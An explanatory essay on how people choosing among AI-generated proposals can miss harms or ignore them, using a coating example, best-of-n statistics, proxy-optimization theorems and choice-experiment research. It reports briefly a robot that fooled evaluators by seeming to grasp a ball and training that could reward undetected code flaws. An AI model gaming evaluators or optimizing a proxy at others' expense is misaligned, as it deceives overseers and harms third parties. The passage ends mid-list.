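# What a human selector cannot see and what the selector does not care about in AI proposals

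## What is the difference between an attribute a selector cannot see and one the selector does not value?

People now often let an AI system search for options and make the final choice themselves. A laboratory has a model generate a thousand candidate materials and makes a few of them, or a marketing team has a language model write fifty slogans and prints one. The person's choice serves as a check on the AI's work, but it can fail to stop a bad property in two ways. The person may not detect the property, as when a building material passes every test and crumbles years later. Or the person may know about it and give it no weight, which happens most easily when it harms someone else. Better information can solve the first problem, but on its own it does nothing about the second.

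### How people choose from what an AI system offers

The *selector* is the person or group that picks. A *proposal* is any option the AI system offers, whether a plan, design, text or decision. The *pool* is the set of *n* proposals from which the selector picks.

Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, recommends an arrangement of this kind as a safer way to use advanced AI on large tasks. His *The open agency model* describes generative models that produce many different plans on request, most of which are discarded. Critics help select among the plans, and separate systems carry out the chosen one within a schedule and a budget.

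Researchers in Texas, Shanghai, Singapore and Sweden built a machine-learning method for designing materials that shed heat. It produced more than 1,500 materials, according to Levy (2025), *AI-Created Materials Could Make Your Energy Bill Cheaper*. heise online's *Cool houses, cool clothes* reports that scientists picked four of these to make and test. Umeå University's *AI-designed paint can cool buildings during heatwaves* reports that a roof painted with the new material kept the indoor temperature 5.6 degrees below that of a building with conventional white paint. It gives mass producibility and cost as the criteria for the best candidates. If the only criteria were cooling, mass producibility and cost, any property unrelated to them kept whatever value the search happened to give it.

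Even for properties a selector's standards cover, choosing is a weak form of control. A commenter on *The open agency model* calculated that picking one proposal out of *n* conveys at most log₂ *n* bits of information about what the selector wants. Picking from four billion proposals, more than anyone could read, conveys at most 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan runs to kilobytes. Picking from 1,500 conveys under 11 bits. The process that produced the pool determines the rest of the plan's content, unless the selector also gives instructions or feedback along the way.

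The selector may also not see every proposal. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes AI systems that generate scientific hypotheses in bulk, with two rounds of selection before a proposal reaches a laboratory or a human reviewer. The hypotheses compete on plausibility, novelty, feasibility and expected information value, and one that ranks high on one criterion can rank low on another.

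### The two definitions and the disclosure test

An *attribute* is a property of a proposal, or of its consequences, that matters to someone, though not necessarily to the selector. For example, a smell that only the neighbours notice is an attribute. An *unperceived attribute* is one that the selector cannot detect when choosing but would weigh if somebody showed it clearly. An *unvalued attribute* is one that the selector gives no weight even when shown it clearly.

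Under the *disclosure test*, an attribute is unperceived if the selector would change their choice once somebody showed it to them clearly, in time and without any effort on their part. If the choice would stay the same, the attribute is unvalued.

The three conditions prevent wrong answers. The attribute has to be shown clearly, because a line on page 340 of an appendix may meet a legal duty to disclose and still leave the reader uninformed. It has to be shown before the contract is signed, because later news cannot change the choice, however much the selector cares. It also has to be shown for free, because a selector may turn down a six-month laboratory study because of its price, which tells an observer little about how much she cares about the result.

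The test is meant for attributes that did not influence the choice. If the selector already knows an attribute and weighs it, there is nothing to disclose. The test is also imprecise when applied to a single choice, because a selector may care about a newly revealed flaw and still keep the proposal for its other merits. Keeping the proposal is good evidence of indifference only when another proposal in the pool lacks the flaw and is nearly as good in every other respect.

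### Four combinations in one choice

In an invented case, a factory manager needs a new coating for the plant's outdoor storage tanks. An AI system gives her 200 proposals, each with a technical report, and she picks one.

The manager finds the coating's cost in the report and cares about it. The coating will crack after ten years, and she would then have to pay to strip and recoat the tanks. She would care a lot about that, but the durability tests stop at two years and nothing in the report hints at the cracking. Rain washes a compound off the coating into a stream, and the runoff harms a village downstream. The first page of the report describes this harm plainly, but she ignores it. The coating also leaves a residue in the soil that lasts sixty years and will harm people not yet born. Nobody has tested for the residue, and if she learned of it, she would care about it no more than she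 cares about the village.

| Attribute | Does the manager see it? | Would she give it weight if she saw it? | Would clear disclosure change her choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Yes | Yes | Nothing left to disclose |
| Cracking after ten years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runoff into the village's stream | Yes | No | No |
| Sixty-year residue | No | No | No |

Under the definitions, the residue counts as unvalued, since showing it to the manager would not change her choice. But suppose she began to care about everyone her factory affects. She could stop choosing coatings with harmful runoff the next morning, because she can already identify them from the reports. She would keep choosing coatings that leave the residue, because she still could not tell them from the others. A perfect soil test would not stop her either if she still did not care about the residue. She will avoid it only if she can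 detect it and also cares about it, so anyone who tries one remedy at a time will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that neither is any use.

Real choices rarely fit neatly into one of these two categories. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents disclosed in litigation to reconstruct a May 1984 meeting at DuPont about PFOA, a compound the company used to make the non-stick material Teflon. No AI system was involved, but the executives had a short list of options: stop using PFOA, keep using it and invest in reducing emissions, or keep using it without that investment. People inside the company already knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down, built up in human blood and had reached the neighbours' tap water. The executives chose the last option, and the company more than doubled production.

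That looks like the example of the manager and the village. The company had set very low exposure limits for its own employees, and the executives heard assurances that exposure was below those limits, but the memo on the meeting does not discuss acceptable exposure for the community. Some of the difference may reflect dose, since workers handled the compound directly. But Shapira and Zingales see no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to harm anyone. The memo left out key details about PFOA and recorded a consensus that low-level chronic exposure posed no health hazard, so some of those in the room may have had incomplete information. The company also chose not to study the compound further, which makes it harder to separate not seeing the harm from not caring about it.

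### How an attribute escapes the choice

The manager cannot see the cracking because nobody has measured it. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service call this imperfect or missing information. For example, a food's producer may know no more than the shopper about its long-term health effects. In other cases, somebody knows and keeps quiet. A person selling a used car knows its faults and has little reason to mention one that they think would lose the sale. Whoever builds or runs the system that supplies the pool could have the same motive.

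A selector can also miss information that is present. The USDA Economic Research Service points out that a shopper who faces ten warnings on one label may be unable to pick out the most important. A large pool of proposals makes this worse. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes how a large volume of AI-generated ideas overloads evaluators, who then rely more on rules of thumb that count against novelty.

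Sometimes a single proposal is enough to tell whether selectors missed an attribute or did not value it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) had business users check data analyses produced by AI. In one task, the AI looked for the best way to raise sales but considered only levels of advertising spending that the company had tried before. Every participant missed this restriction, even though higher spending was an obvious option to consider and spotting the restriction took no technical skill. The researchers hypothesized that such decisions get lost in paragraphs of text, and that users struggle to imagine the AI deciding otherwise.

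Failing to imagine alternatives is close to having no concept of the attribute at all. The risk is greatest when the system proposes something unfamiliar, which is also when it is most useful. According to Chemical Processing's *How PPG Is Using AI to Crack Coatings Formulation*, the model that the paint maker PPG uses is attractive because it can show expert engineers formulations they would not have considered. An engineer who has never encountered a type of coating may not know what to ask about it.

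Some attributes appear too late for the selector to see. Damage from PFOA can lie dormant in the body for decades. In 2012, 28 years after the meeting, an independent science panel linked DuPont's emissions to six types of disease.

When a selector does not value an attribute, the main reason is whom it affects. The people in the village are strangers to the manager. The people the residue will harm do not exist yet, so they cannot complain to her, refuse to buy from her or sue. Animals are in much the same position. Some shoppers buy only free-range chicken, but the USDA Economic Research Service observes that this does not achieve humane treatment of chickens while most shoppers keep buying the other kind. If the stream fed a competitor's fish farm instead of a village, the manager might even count the runoff in the coating's favour.

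Whether an attribute is "unvalued" depends on its weight in the choice, which can differ from the selector's opinions. The same economists imagine a diner who believes that sea turtles deserve strict legal protection but orders turtle soup anyway because he thinks one small bowl makes no difference. Showing him the turtle's fate would not change his order, so he would fail the disclosure test despite his sincere belief.

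### Credence goods and externalities

Economists studied both problems long before AI systems made proposals. In 1970, Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of petrol, whose quality buyers already know, clothes, which they can inspect before paying, and wine, which they judge by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example, because an owner whose car runs again still does not know whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

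Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe how an expert may do too little, do more than the customer needs, or do the cheap job and charge for the expensive one. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Either the better-informed patients chose differently or surgeons treated them differently. In both cases, the ability to judge the proposal seems to have affected the outcome, as we would expect when an attribute is unperceived.

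More recent work gives the expert's role to a machine. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports experiments on credence goods markets in which customers may face a language model, and examines how far they trust it and how honest it stays when dishonesty is profitable. These markets only partly resemble AI proposals, because the seller of a standard credence good knows the truth. In the manager's pool, perhaps nobody knows that the coating will crack, so an honest supplier would not be enough to protect her.

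An *externality* is a cost or benefit to people outside a deal that the price doesn't reflect. Alfred Marshall developed the idea in the 1890s, and Arthur Pigou popularized it in the 1920s. Pollution, such as the manager's runoff, is the textbook example. In *Economics of Food Labeling*, Golan, Kuchler and colleagues (2001) distinguish externalities from the information problem. They conclude that mandatory labels work best where the seller knows something the buyer does not, and that labels rarely do much about environmental and other externalities.

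Credence attributes and externalities do not line up perfectly with unperceived and unvalued attributes. A cost is external when someone else bears it and the price does not reflect it, whether or not the person choosing sees the cost or cares about it. A manager who cared about the village would avoid the runoff even if she had no financial reason to. Credence attributes can concern the buyer or the public. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Credence attributes* gives the example of shoppers who want pesticide-free food for their own health and cannot easily check the claim, and it distinguishes such private benefits from claims about public goods. A hard-to-check claim about a public good can involve both a credence attribute and an externality, as the sixty-year residue does.

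## Why do the two problems produce the same choices?

Someone who knew only which coating the factory manager picked could not tell that she was unaware of the cracking but indifferent to the runoff. An attribute affects a choice only to the extent that the selector both perceives it and values it. If either is completely missing, the attribute has no effect.

### The choice weight

Suppose the selector gives every proposal a score and picks the one with the highest. The *choice weight* of an attribute, *b*, is the number of points that one more unit of the attribute adds to the score:

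*b* = *a* × *v*

Here *a* is how fully the selector perceives the attribute, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and *v* is how much she values each unit of it. For the cracking, *v* is high but *a* is 0; for the runoff, *a* is 1 but *v* is 0; and for the sixty-year residue, both are 0. The choice weight is therefore 0 in all three cases, and the manager would rank the coatings in the same order if none of these harms existed.

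Economists who study inattention use a similar formula. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2017) describes a person who works with a weighted average of an attribute's true value and a default, the value that comes to mind without any thought. The true value has weight *m*, which corresponds to *a* here, and the default has weight 1 − *m*. A manager with no information about durability would assume that each coating lasts about as long as coatings usually do. This default is the same for every coating, so it cancels out when she compares two of them. If one coating lasts ten years longer than another, she perceives a difference of *a* × 10 years, which adds *a* × 10 × *v* points to the longer-lasting coating's score.

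Perception can also be partial. In one of Gabaix's models, a person sees a measurement with random error and relies on it less when the error is larger. If the error varies as much as the attribute, *m* is one half. If the measurement carries no information, as with a two-year test of a coating that cracks after ten, *m* is 0. In the studies he surveys, buyers face a price with a hard-to-notice part, such as a sales tax, and the average estimate of *m* is 0.44, so that figure does not describe people choosing among AI proposals.

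The two problems produce the same choices even when the weight is merely too low. A selector who perceives 44% of each difference in durability and values durability fully makes the same choices as one who perceives the whole difference and values durability 44% as much. Gabaix discusses this ambiguity in people who put too little weight on their own future. A single number scales down everything that will happen to them later, and economists can interpret that number as a misperception or as a preference. If it is a misperception, Gabaix would judge policies by what the person would want if they perceived the future accurately. If it reflects a conflict between a person's present and future selves, he thinks the right standard is unclear. We can infer only the product *b* from choices, so separating *a* from *v* takes further evidence, such as how the choices change when the information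 changes.

### What picking the best of *n* does to an ignored attribute

Selection can change an attribute a great deal even when its choice weight is 0, because the attribute may be correlated with others that the selector weighs. To see how much in a simple model, assume that the AI system draws *n* proposals independently, and that the score and the ignored attribute each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and the ignored attribute. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when proposals with high scores tend to do badly on the attribute.

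We first need the winner's score. The highest of *n* scores is below a given value only if all *n* are, so the probability of this is the probability for a single score raised to the power *n*. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) uses this to calculate an average highest score of 1.54 for *n* = 10. A table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 for *n* = 100. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24 for *n* = 1,000. Going from 100 proposals to 1,000 adds only 0.73, so larger pools bring diminishing returns.

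When the score and the ignored attribute are jointly normal, proposals that score *s* standard deviations above average have an average value of *r* × *s* on the ignored attribute. The selector looked only at the score, so once we know a proposal's score, knowing that it won adds no information about the ignored attribute. The winner's average value on that attribute is therefore *r* times the average highest score.

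| Proposals in the pool | Winner's score | Ignored attribute if *r* = −0.5 | If *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.77 | 0 | +0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.25 | 0 | +1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.62 | 0 | +1.62 |

With *r* = −0.5 and 100 proposals, the ignored attribute ends up 1.25 standard deviations below average, which is worse than about 89% of what the AI system could have offered. This result depends on the correlation and the number of proposals, not on *a* or *v* separately, so it is the same whether the selector could not see the attribute or did not care about it.

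With *r* = 0, the winner is on average no better or worse on the attribute than a proposal picked at random. With a positive *r*, selection improves the attribute even though no one is trying to improve it. The villagers could be lucky if the cheapest coatings happened to shed the least, but the manager's choice would not cause cheap coatings to shed less.

These figures are averages over many pools. Even with *r* = −0.5 and 100 proposals, the winner would be better than average on the ignored attribute in about one pool in twelve.

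### Disclosing the cracking

The same model can show what happens when the manager becomes able to see durability but still doesn't care about it. Suppose she starts by choosing from 100 coatings, instead of 200, on cheapness alone. Cheapness and durability have a correlation of −0.5, since cheaper coatings tend to crack sooner. She gets a coating that is 2.51 standard deviations cheaper than average and 1.25 standard deviations less durable.

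Now somebody shows the manager how long every coating will really last. She values durability as much as cheapness, so her new score is the sum of the two. The variance of that sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1 and the winner still scores 2.51 on average. Durability's correlation with the new score is its correlation with cheapness plus its correlation with itself, or −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. The winner's average durability therefore rises from −1.25 to 0.5 × 2.51 = +1.25. By the same reasoning, its average cheapness falls from 2.51 to 1.25. The sum, which is what she values, doubles from 1.25 to 2.51.

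The manager still gives no weight to the villagers' welfare. Suppose their welfare has a correlation of −0.5 with cheapness and 0 with durability. Its correlation with the new score is then −0.5 + 0 = −0.5, so it stays at −1.25. But the substance that prevents cracks might also harm the stream, so that the villagers' welfare has a correlation of −0.25 with durability. Its correlation with the new score would then be −0.75, and their welfare would fall to −1.88, worse than under about 97% of the possible coatings.

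| Attribute | Manager sees cheapness only | Durability shown, unrelated to villagers' welfare | Durability shown, correlation of −0.25 with villagers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapness | +2.51 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Durability | −1.25 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Villagers' welfare | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.88 |

So showing the selector more can leave third parties worse off, though it does not have to. If durable coatings washed off less and the correlation were +0.25, the villagers would improve from −1.25 to −0.63. The disclosure may also be good on the whole even when it hurts them. In the last column, the equally weighted sum of the three attributes rises from 0 before the disclosure to 0.63 after it, but the manager gets the entire gain and the villagers bear part of the loss.

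The villagers' unchanged −1.25 in the middle column depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If cheapness and durability were unrelated, the standard deviation of their sum would be 1.41 instead of 1. Cheapness would then have less influence on the choice, and the villagers' welfare would rise to −0.89. With the example's original numbers, if the villagers' welfare is unrelated to durability and the manager weighs it equally with cheapness and durability, then durability and the villagers' welfare both end at +1.25 and cheapness is average.

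The disclosure also works only to the extent that she pays attention to it. Suppose that she still values durability fully but perceives it with Gabaix's average attention of 0.44. Durability would then end at −0.17, and it would take a choice weight of 0.5 to bring it up to average. A poor result on some attribute is therefore weak evidence that the selector ignored it completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point with an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. The agent has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it cares about both. But with the wrong trade-off between them, its best plan is to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many meals as possible.

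### What the normal model leaves out

The most questionable assumption is that the correlation stays the same however hard anyone selects. Cheapness and harm to the village might be only loosely related among ordinary coatings, but the cheapest coating out of a million may be cheap for a strange reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that even if a measure correlates positively with a goal in some reference set, maximizing the measure may not maximize the goal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also notes that a correlation can vanish once somebody optimizes for one of the two attributes. The reassuring right-hand column of the first table is therefore less dependable for large pools.

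The model also treats the AI system as a source of independent random draws. A system with information about the selector's standards can search for proposals that meet them. If it does, the number of proposals the manager sees understates how much selection has already taken place. Conversely, a hundred small variations on one idea give her fewer real alternatives than a hundred independent proposals would.

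Standard deviations also don't measure how serious a harm is, only where a proposal stands relative to the others in the pool. If every coating were almost harmless, the villagers at −1.88 might notice a faint smell, but if some were poisonous, the same figure could mean illness. Real harms also often have thresholds, such as the point at which a coating cracks.

### When an objective omits an attribute

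The model takes *r* as given and does not explain why it would be negative. One reason is that attributes compete for the same resources. If some coatings in a pool are badly made, the better ones may be both cheaper and cleaner. Once an AI system has removed the waste from all of them, making a coating cheaper may require giving up something else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the extreme version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, an AI system acts on behalf of a principal, who may be a person or a company. The principal's utility (how good a situation is by her own standards) increases with each of several attributes. She gives the system a proxy, a simplified objective that covers only some of them, and the system changes the world to raise the proxy as far as it can. It cannot raise every attribute at once because each uses up part of a limited budget.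 Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little and use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have finished. The system would give up any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy if there were no better way to get that gain.

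Neth illustrates this with an example in which value is the sum of happiness and beauty. The cost of each doubles with every extra unit, and the total budget is 20. The best state within the budget has about 3.32 units of each. A system told to maximize happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, total value falls from 6 to about 4.25.

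Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which the principal's loss has no limit, meaning that the system will push her utility below any given level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens for every proxy that omits an attribute exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states above that level is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this, as when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, down to almost nothing.

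The proof starts with the set of feasible states where the principal's utility is at least the named level. By compactness, one of these states has the highest proxy value. If an attribute omitted from the proxy can still be lowered from that state, the system can trade it for more of an attribute in the proxy. This gives a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so the system must end up outside the set, where the principal's utility is below the named level.

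Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, as it does with every other pair of attributes they could have chosen. These designers leave out community well-being because it is hard to measure, but a designer who could measure it and did not care about it would write the same proxy and get the same recommendations.

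Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak to guarantee a loss, because an attribute's floor may be high enough to prevent one. If his imaginary world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. He also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can also fail in those cases. He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If it holds, optimizing the proxy to the end leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. This condition is easier to check against a real case, but it still covers only the end of the process, not how soon the decline begins.

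Best-of-*n* selection is much milder than this kind of optimization. A selector with 100 proposals leaves the ignored attribute 1.25 standard deviations below average when *r* is −0.5, which may be far above its minimum. The theorem describes what a much more powerful search would do with the same objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about agents that pursue a fixed objective based on outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe. They measure the catastrophe by the designer's preferences, just as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure the loss by the principal's utility.

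### When the omitted attribute matters only to others

The second theorem does not cover a principal who does not care about the village, because it assumes that her utility rises with every attribute in the model. Neth points out that the first theorem's proof requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it includes and the cost to rise with every attribute, but does not use the principal's true utility. So if cleaner runoff uses money that could make the coating cheaper, a system that fully optimizes for cheapness and durability will reduce the villagers' welfare to its minimum, whether or not the manager cares about them.

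The loss to the principal does not carry over. Suppose the manager's proxy includes everything she values. The system then gives her the best result she could have, while the villagers end up worst off. She has not mistaken her own interests, so a theorem about losses to her own utility gives her no reason to change anything.

Proving a loss here requires a utility function that also counts the villagers. Neth's version of the model allows this, since its attributes can be the well-being of different people, provided there is a correct way to weigh one person's well-being against another's. The manager's complete preferences are then an incomplete proxy, and under the same conditions the second theorem implies a loss by the broader utility function, though she could be gaining throughout by her own preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences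 to future work. Neth suggests thinking of the attributes as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where the omitted ones are people whom nobody represents. A fair bargain plausibly would not leave them with nothing, but that is a judgment about fairness and does not follow from what the manager wants.

The difference also affects whether the process corrects itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a principal can gain by regularly updating the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most to her at the time, as long as the system does not waste resources or change the world too fast between updates. A manager who learned that her coatings were cracking would add durability to the objective at the next update. She would never add the villagers' welfare, because more of it would not increase her utility in any state. She could see their welfare decline at every update and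 the guarantee would still hold, because it covers only improvement by her own standard.

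## How can an observer tell which problem is present?

An observer cannot tell from a selector's choices alone whether she missed something in a proposal or did not value it. Telling these apart requires, for example, an experiment that changes what she sees, a question about her reasons, or an assumption about how she decides.

### Why watching more choices does not help

Two factory managers, Ruth and Carl, buy coatings from the same AI system. Ruth cares about the village downstream but cannot interpret the chemical terms the reports use to describe the runoff. Carl understands the reports but does not care about the village. In the formula *b* = *a* × *v*, Ruth's *a* for the runoff is 0 and Carl's *v* is 0. If they agree about everything else, they will make the same purchases, so an observer cannot tell from any number of purchases which problem is present.

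Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's biases, false beliefs and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and tries to recover both the reward function and the planner.

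Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always behave the same way. Carl's purchases are therefore compatible with his loving the village, hating it or having no opinion about it.

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, so this ambiguity is harmless. Two different goals can also lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but watching a perfectly rational agent in enough environments will distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that more observation does not remove, because it comes from not knowing how rational the agent is. Their theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in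 every situation.

A natural reply is that most of these explanations are far-fetched and that we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Three absurd explanations of Ruth's purchases do very well on this measure:

- She wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- She wants to make exactly the choices she makes, and she makes them perfectly.
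- She wants to avoid those choices and gets every decision backwards.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because it has to generate her behaviour. A realistic one also has to specify the strength of each bias, including details such as how it varies between goods. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

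Simplicity also fails to rule out the reverse of a realistic explanation. If we flip the sign of everything Ruth wants and have her pursue the opposite of her wants, the program is almost the same length and produces the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that realistic explanations are longer than the absurd ones.

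Suppose every report now includes a plain description of the runoff. Ruth switches to a cleaner coating and Carl does not, but Ruth's switch has two possible explanations. She may have cared about the runoff all along, or she may care only about cost and have panicked when she saw the warning. To prefer the first explanation, an observer has to assume that people make choices closer to what they want when they can see clearly what they are choosing.

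Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative* because observation alone cannot supply it. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The disclosure test depends on one that most people would accept.

### How survey economists met the same problem

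In a *choice experiment*, survey respondents choose between options that differ in several attributes, such as a route's travel time and toll. The researcher then estimates how much weight people give each attribute. The standard analysis assumes everybody considers all of them. When somebody ignores one, economists call it *attribute non-attendance*. An estimated weight of zero on the toll could mean that a driver never looked at it, or looked and did not mind paying.

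Whether people overlooked something or did not care about it can change a policy estimate a great deal. Suppose half the respondents give a clean river no weight, and the other half would each pay $40 for it. If the first half overlooked the river and otherwise resemble the rest, the average value is $40. If they read about it and did not care, the average is $20.

Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, studied 205 people in Sydney. Each made 16 choices between their current route and two hypothetical ones, and afterwards said which attributes they had ignored. An ignored attribute should have no weight in a person's choices, but people who said they had ignored the toll gave it about 37% as much weight as everyone else did, and people who said they had ignored running costs gave them about 49%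 as much. Some may have ignored an attribute only in certain choices, or may have thought it less important.

Hess and Hensher also tried to infer from the choices alone which attributes each person had ignored. They estimated how the weights varied across the whole sample, then used each person's 16 choices to calculate a likely range for that person's own weights. If the standard deviation of an estimate was more than twice its mean, they could not distinguish the weight from zero, and they classed the person as having ignored that attribute. They describe this cut-off as "rather arbitrary".

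| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Choices suggest they ignored it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 12.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% |
| Time in slow traffic | 15.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Running costs | 28.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Toll | 8.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Variability of travel time | 29.8% | 29.3% | 9.3% |

The two methods give nearly identical totals for variability but mostly pick out different people. The groups share 9.3% of respondents, and we would expect an overlap of about 8.7% even if the methods were unrelated.

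Hess and Hensher lean towards trusting the choices. When they estimated new weights for people whose choices suggested they had ignored an attribute, none of the weights differed significantly from zero, and the model fitted slightly better. This check is partly circular, because they had used the same choices to sort people. Even a perfect version of the method would find only the people whose choice weight is zero, and could not separate drivers who never looked at the toll from those who did not mind paying it.

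*Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* reports the reasons people gave for ignoring an attribute. Some said that it made no difference to them, which makes it an unvalued attribute. Others said they had wanted to simplify the choices, but their answers showed that they had not ignored the attribute completely. A third group gave protest-like reasons that convey essentially nothing about their preferences. The paper concludes that the standard treatment, which removes every supposedly ignored attribute from the calculation, is wrong because it discards evidence of real indifference and what the simplifiers' choices reveal.

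Economists who run choice experiments rarely check whether respondents ignored some of the attributes. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, reviewed 70 choice-experiment articles published in six environmental and resource economics journals between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 48 did not mention the problem, and only two made it a main part of their analysis. Hindsley and colleagues suggest this may be partly because of the extra work and doubts about self-reports. They also acknowledge that researchers using a model can confuse inattention with real differences in taste.

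Their own re-analysis of older data shows how much estimates can depend on the answer. They fitted a model with two groups, one that weighs every attribute and a "non-attendance" group that weighs none, to the choices of 485 anglers who had compared charter fishing trips. The model put 45% of the anglers in the non-attendance group. Its estimates of the value of being allowed to keep more fish were 14% to 27% higher than a standard model's for most kinds of fish and 26% lower for king mackerel. In a survey about restoring Sarasota Bay in Florida, the same method lowered every estimate by 15% to 20%. But an angler who read every line and liked both trips equally would also look like a member of the non-attendance group.

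*Investigating the Effect of Attribute Non-Attendance in Different Elicitation Formats* (2025) compared a hypothetical survey with three non-hypothetical formats. Accounting for the attributes people said they had ignored made the models fit better and changed the estimates of what people would pay, but it did not substantially improve predictions. This may be because predicting a choice requires only the weight each attribute has in that choice, at least while people keep seeing the same information. The reason for a low weight becomes important when that information changes.

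### Correcting feedback for what the evaluator believed

A related problem arises when developers train an AI system on human ratings of its behaviour, because evaluators sometimes see only part of what it did. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video praised a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what evaluators believe happened. The praise would then count in favour of grasping the ball, because that is what the evaluators thought they saw.

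Their theory breaks behaviour down into *features*, such as "contains a security flaw". The evaluator's rating is the sum, over all features, of how strongly she believes each is present times how much she likes or dislikes it. If we know her ratings and her beliefs, we can often solve for her likes and dislikes. We can then use these to rate the behaviour by the features it actually had.

Lang and Forré give an example about computer code, to which I have added numbers. Suppose an evaluator gives 3 points to code that works and 3 points to other code that works but has a security flaw she did not notice. If she never notices a flaw in anything she rates, her ratings are equally consistent with a flaw being worth −10, 0 or +10 points to her. A developer who guessed wrong could train the AI system to add flaws. Lang and Forré call the differences that the ratings leave open *ambiguity*.

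One more rating can show which problem is present. Suppose an evaluator values working code at 3 points and has given that score to code whose security flaw she missed. If she then notices the same flaw in other working code and rates it −7, the flaw must be worth −10 to her, so the code she misjudged also deserves −7. If she notices the flaw and still gives 3 points, the flaw is worth 0 to her. The method can therefore separate an attribute whose value to the evaluator is unknown from one that she sees and does not value, without requiring her to understand everything she rates.

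The method does require her to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes, and her beliefs must vary enough between cases. If she believed that security flaws and syntax errors always occurred together in code, her ratings could not show which she disliked. The observer also needs an accurate picture of what she believed. An observer who assumes she missed flaws that she noticed and tolerated will mistake her indifference for ignorance. In terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Lang and Forré supply a part of the planner that the ratings alone could not have provided.

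They suggest building that picture with AI. One large model would represent what is actually present in the behaviour, and another version of it would imitate the evaluator's more limited understanding. That version might be prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or taken from an earlier stage of training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. The method would also need a model that can recognize what the evaluator misses. It might work for a flaw in code, but not for the coating's sixty-year residue if the model could not detect the residue either.

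### Showing the attribute and watching what changes

An observer who can change what the selector sees has a more direct method:

1. Show the attribute clearly for every proposal in the pool.
2. Check that the selector has understood it.
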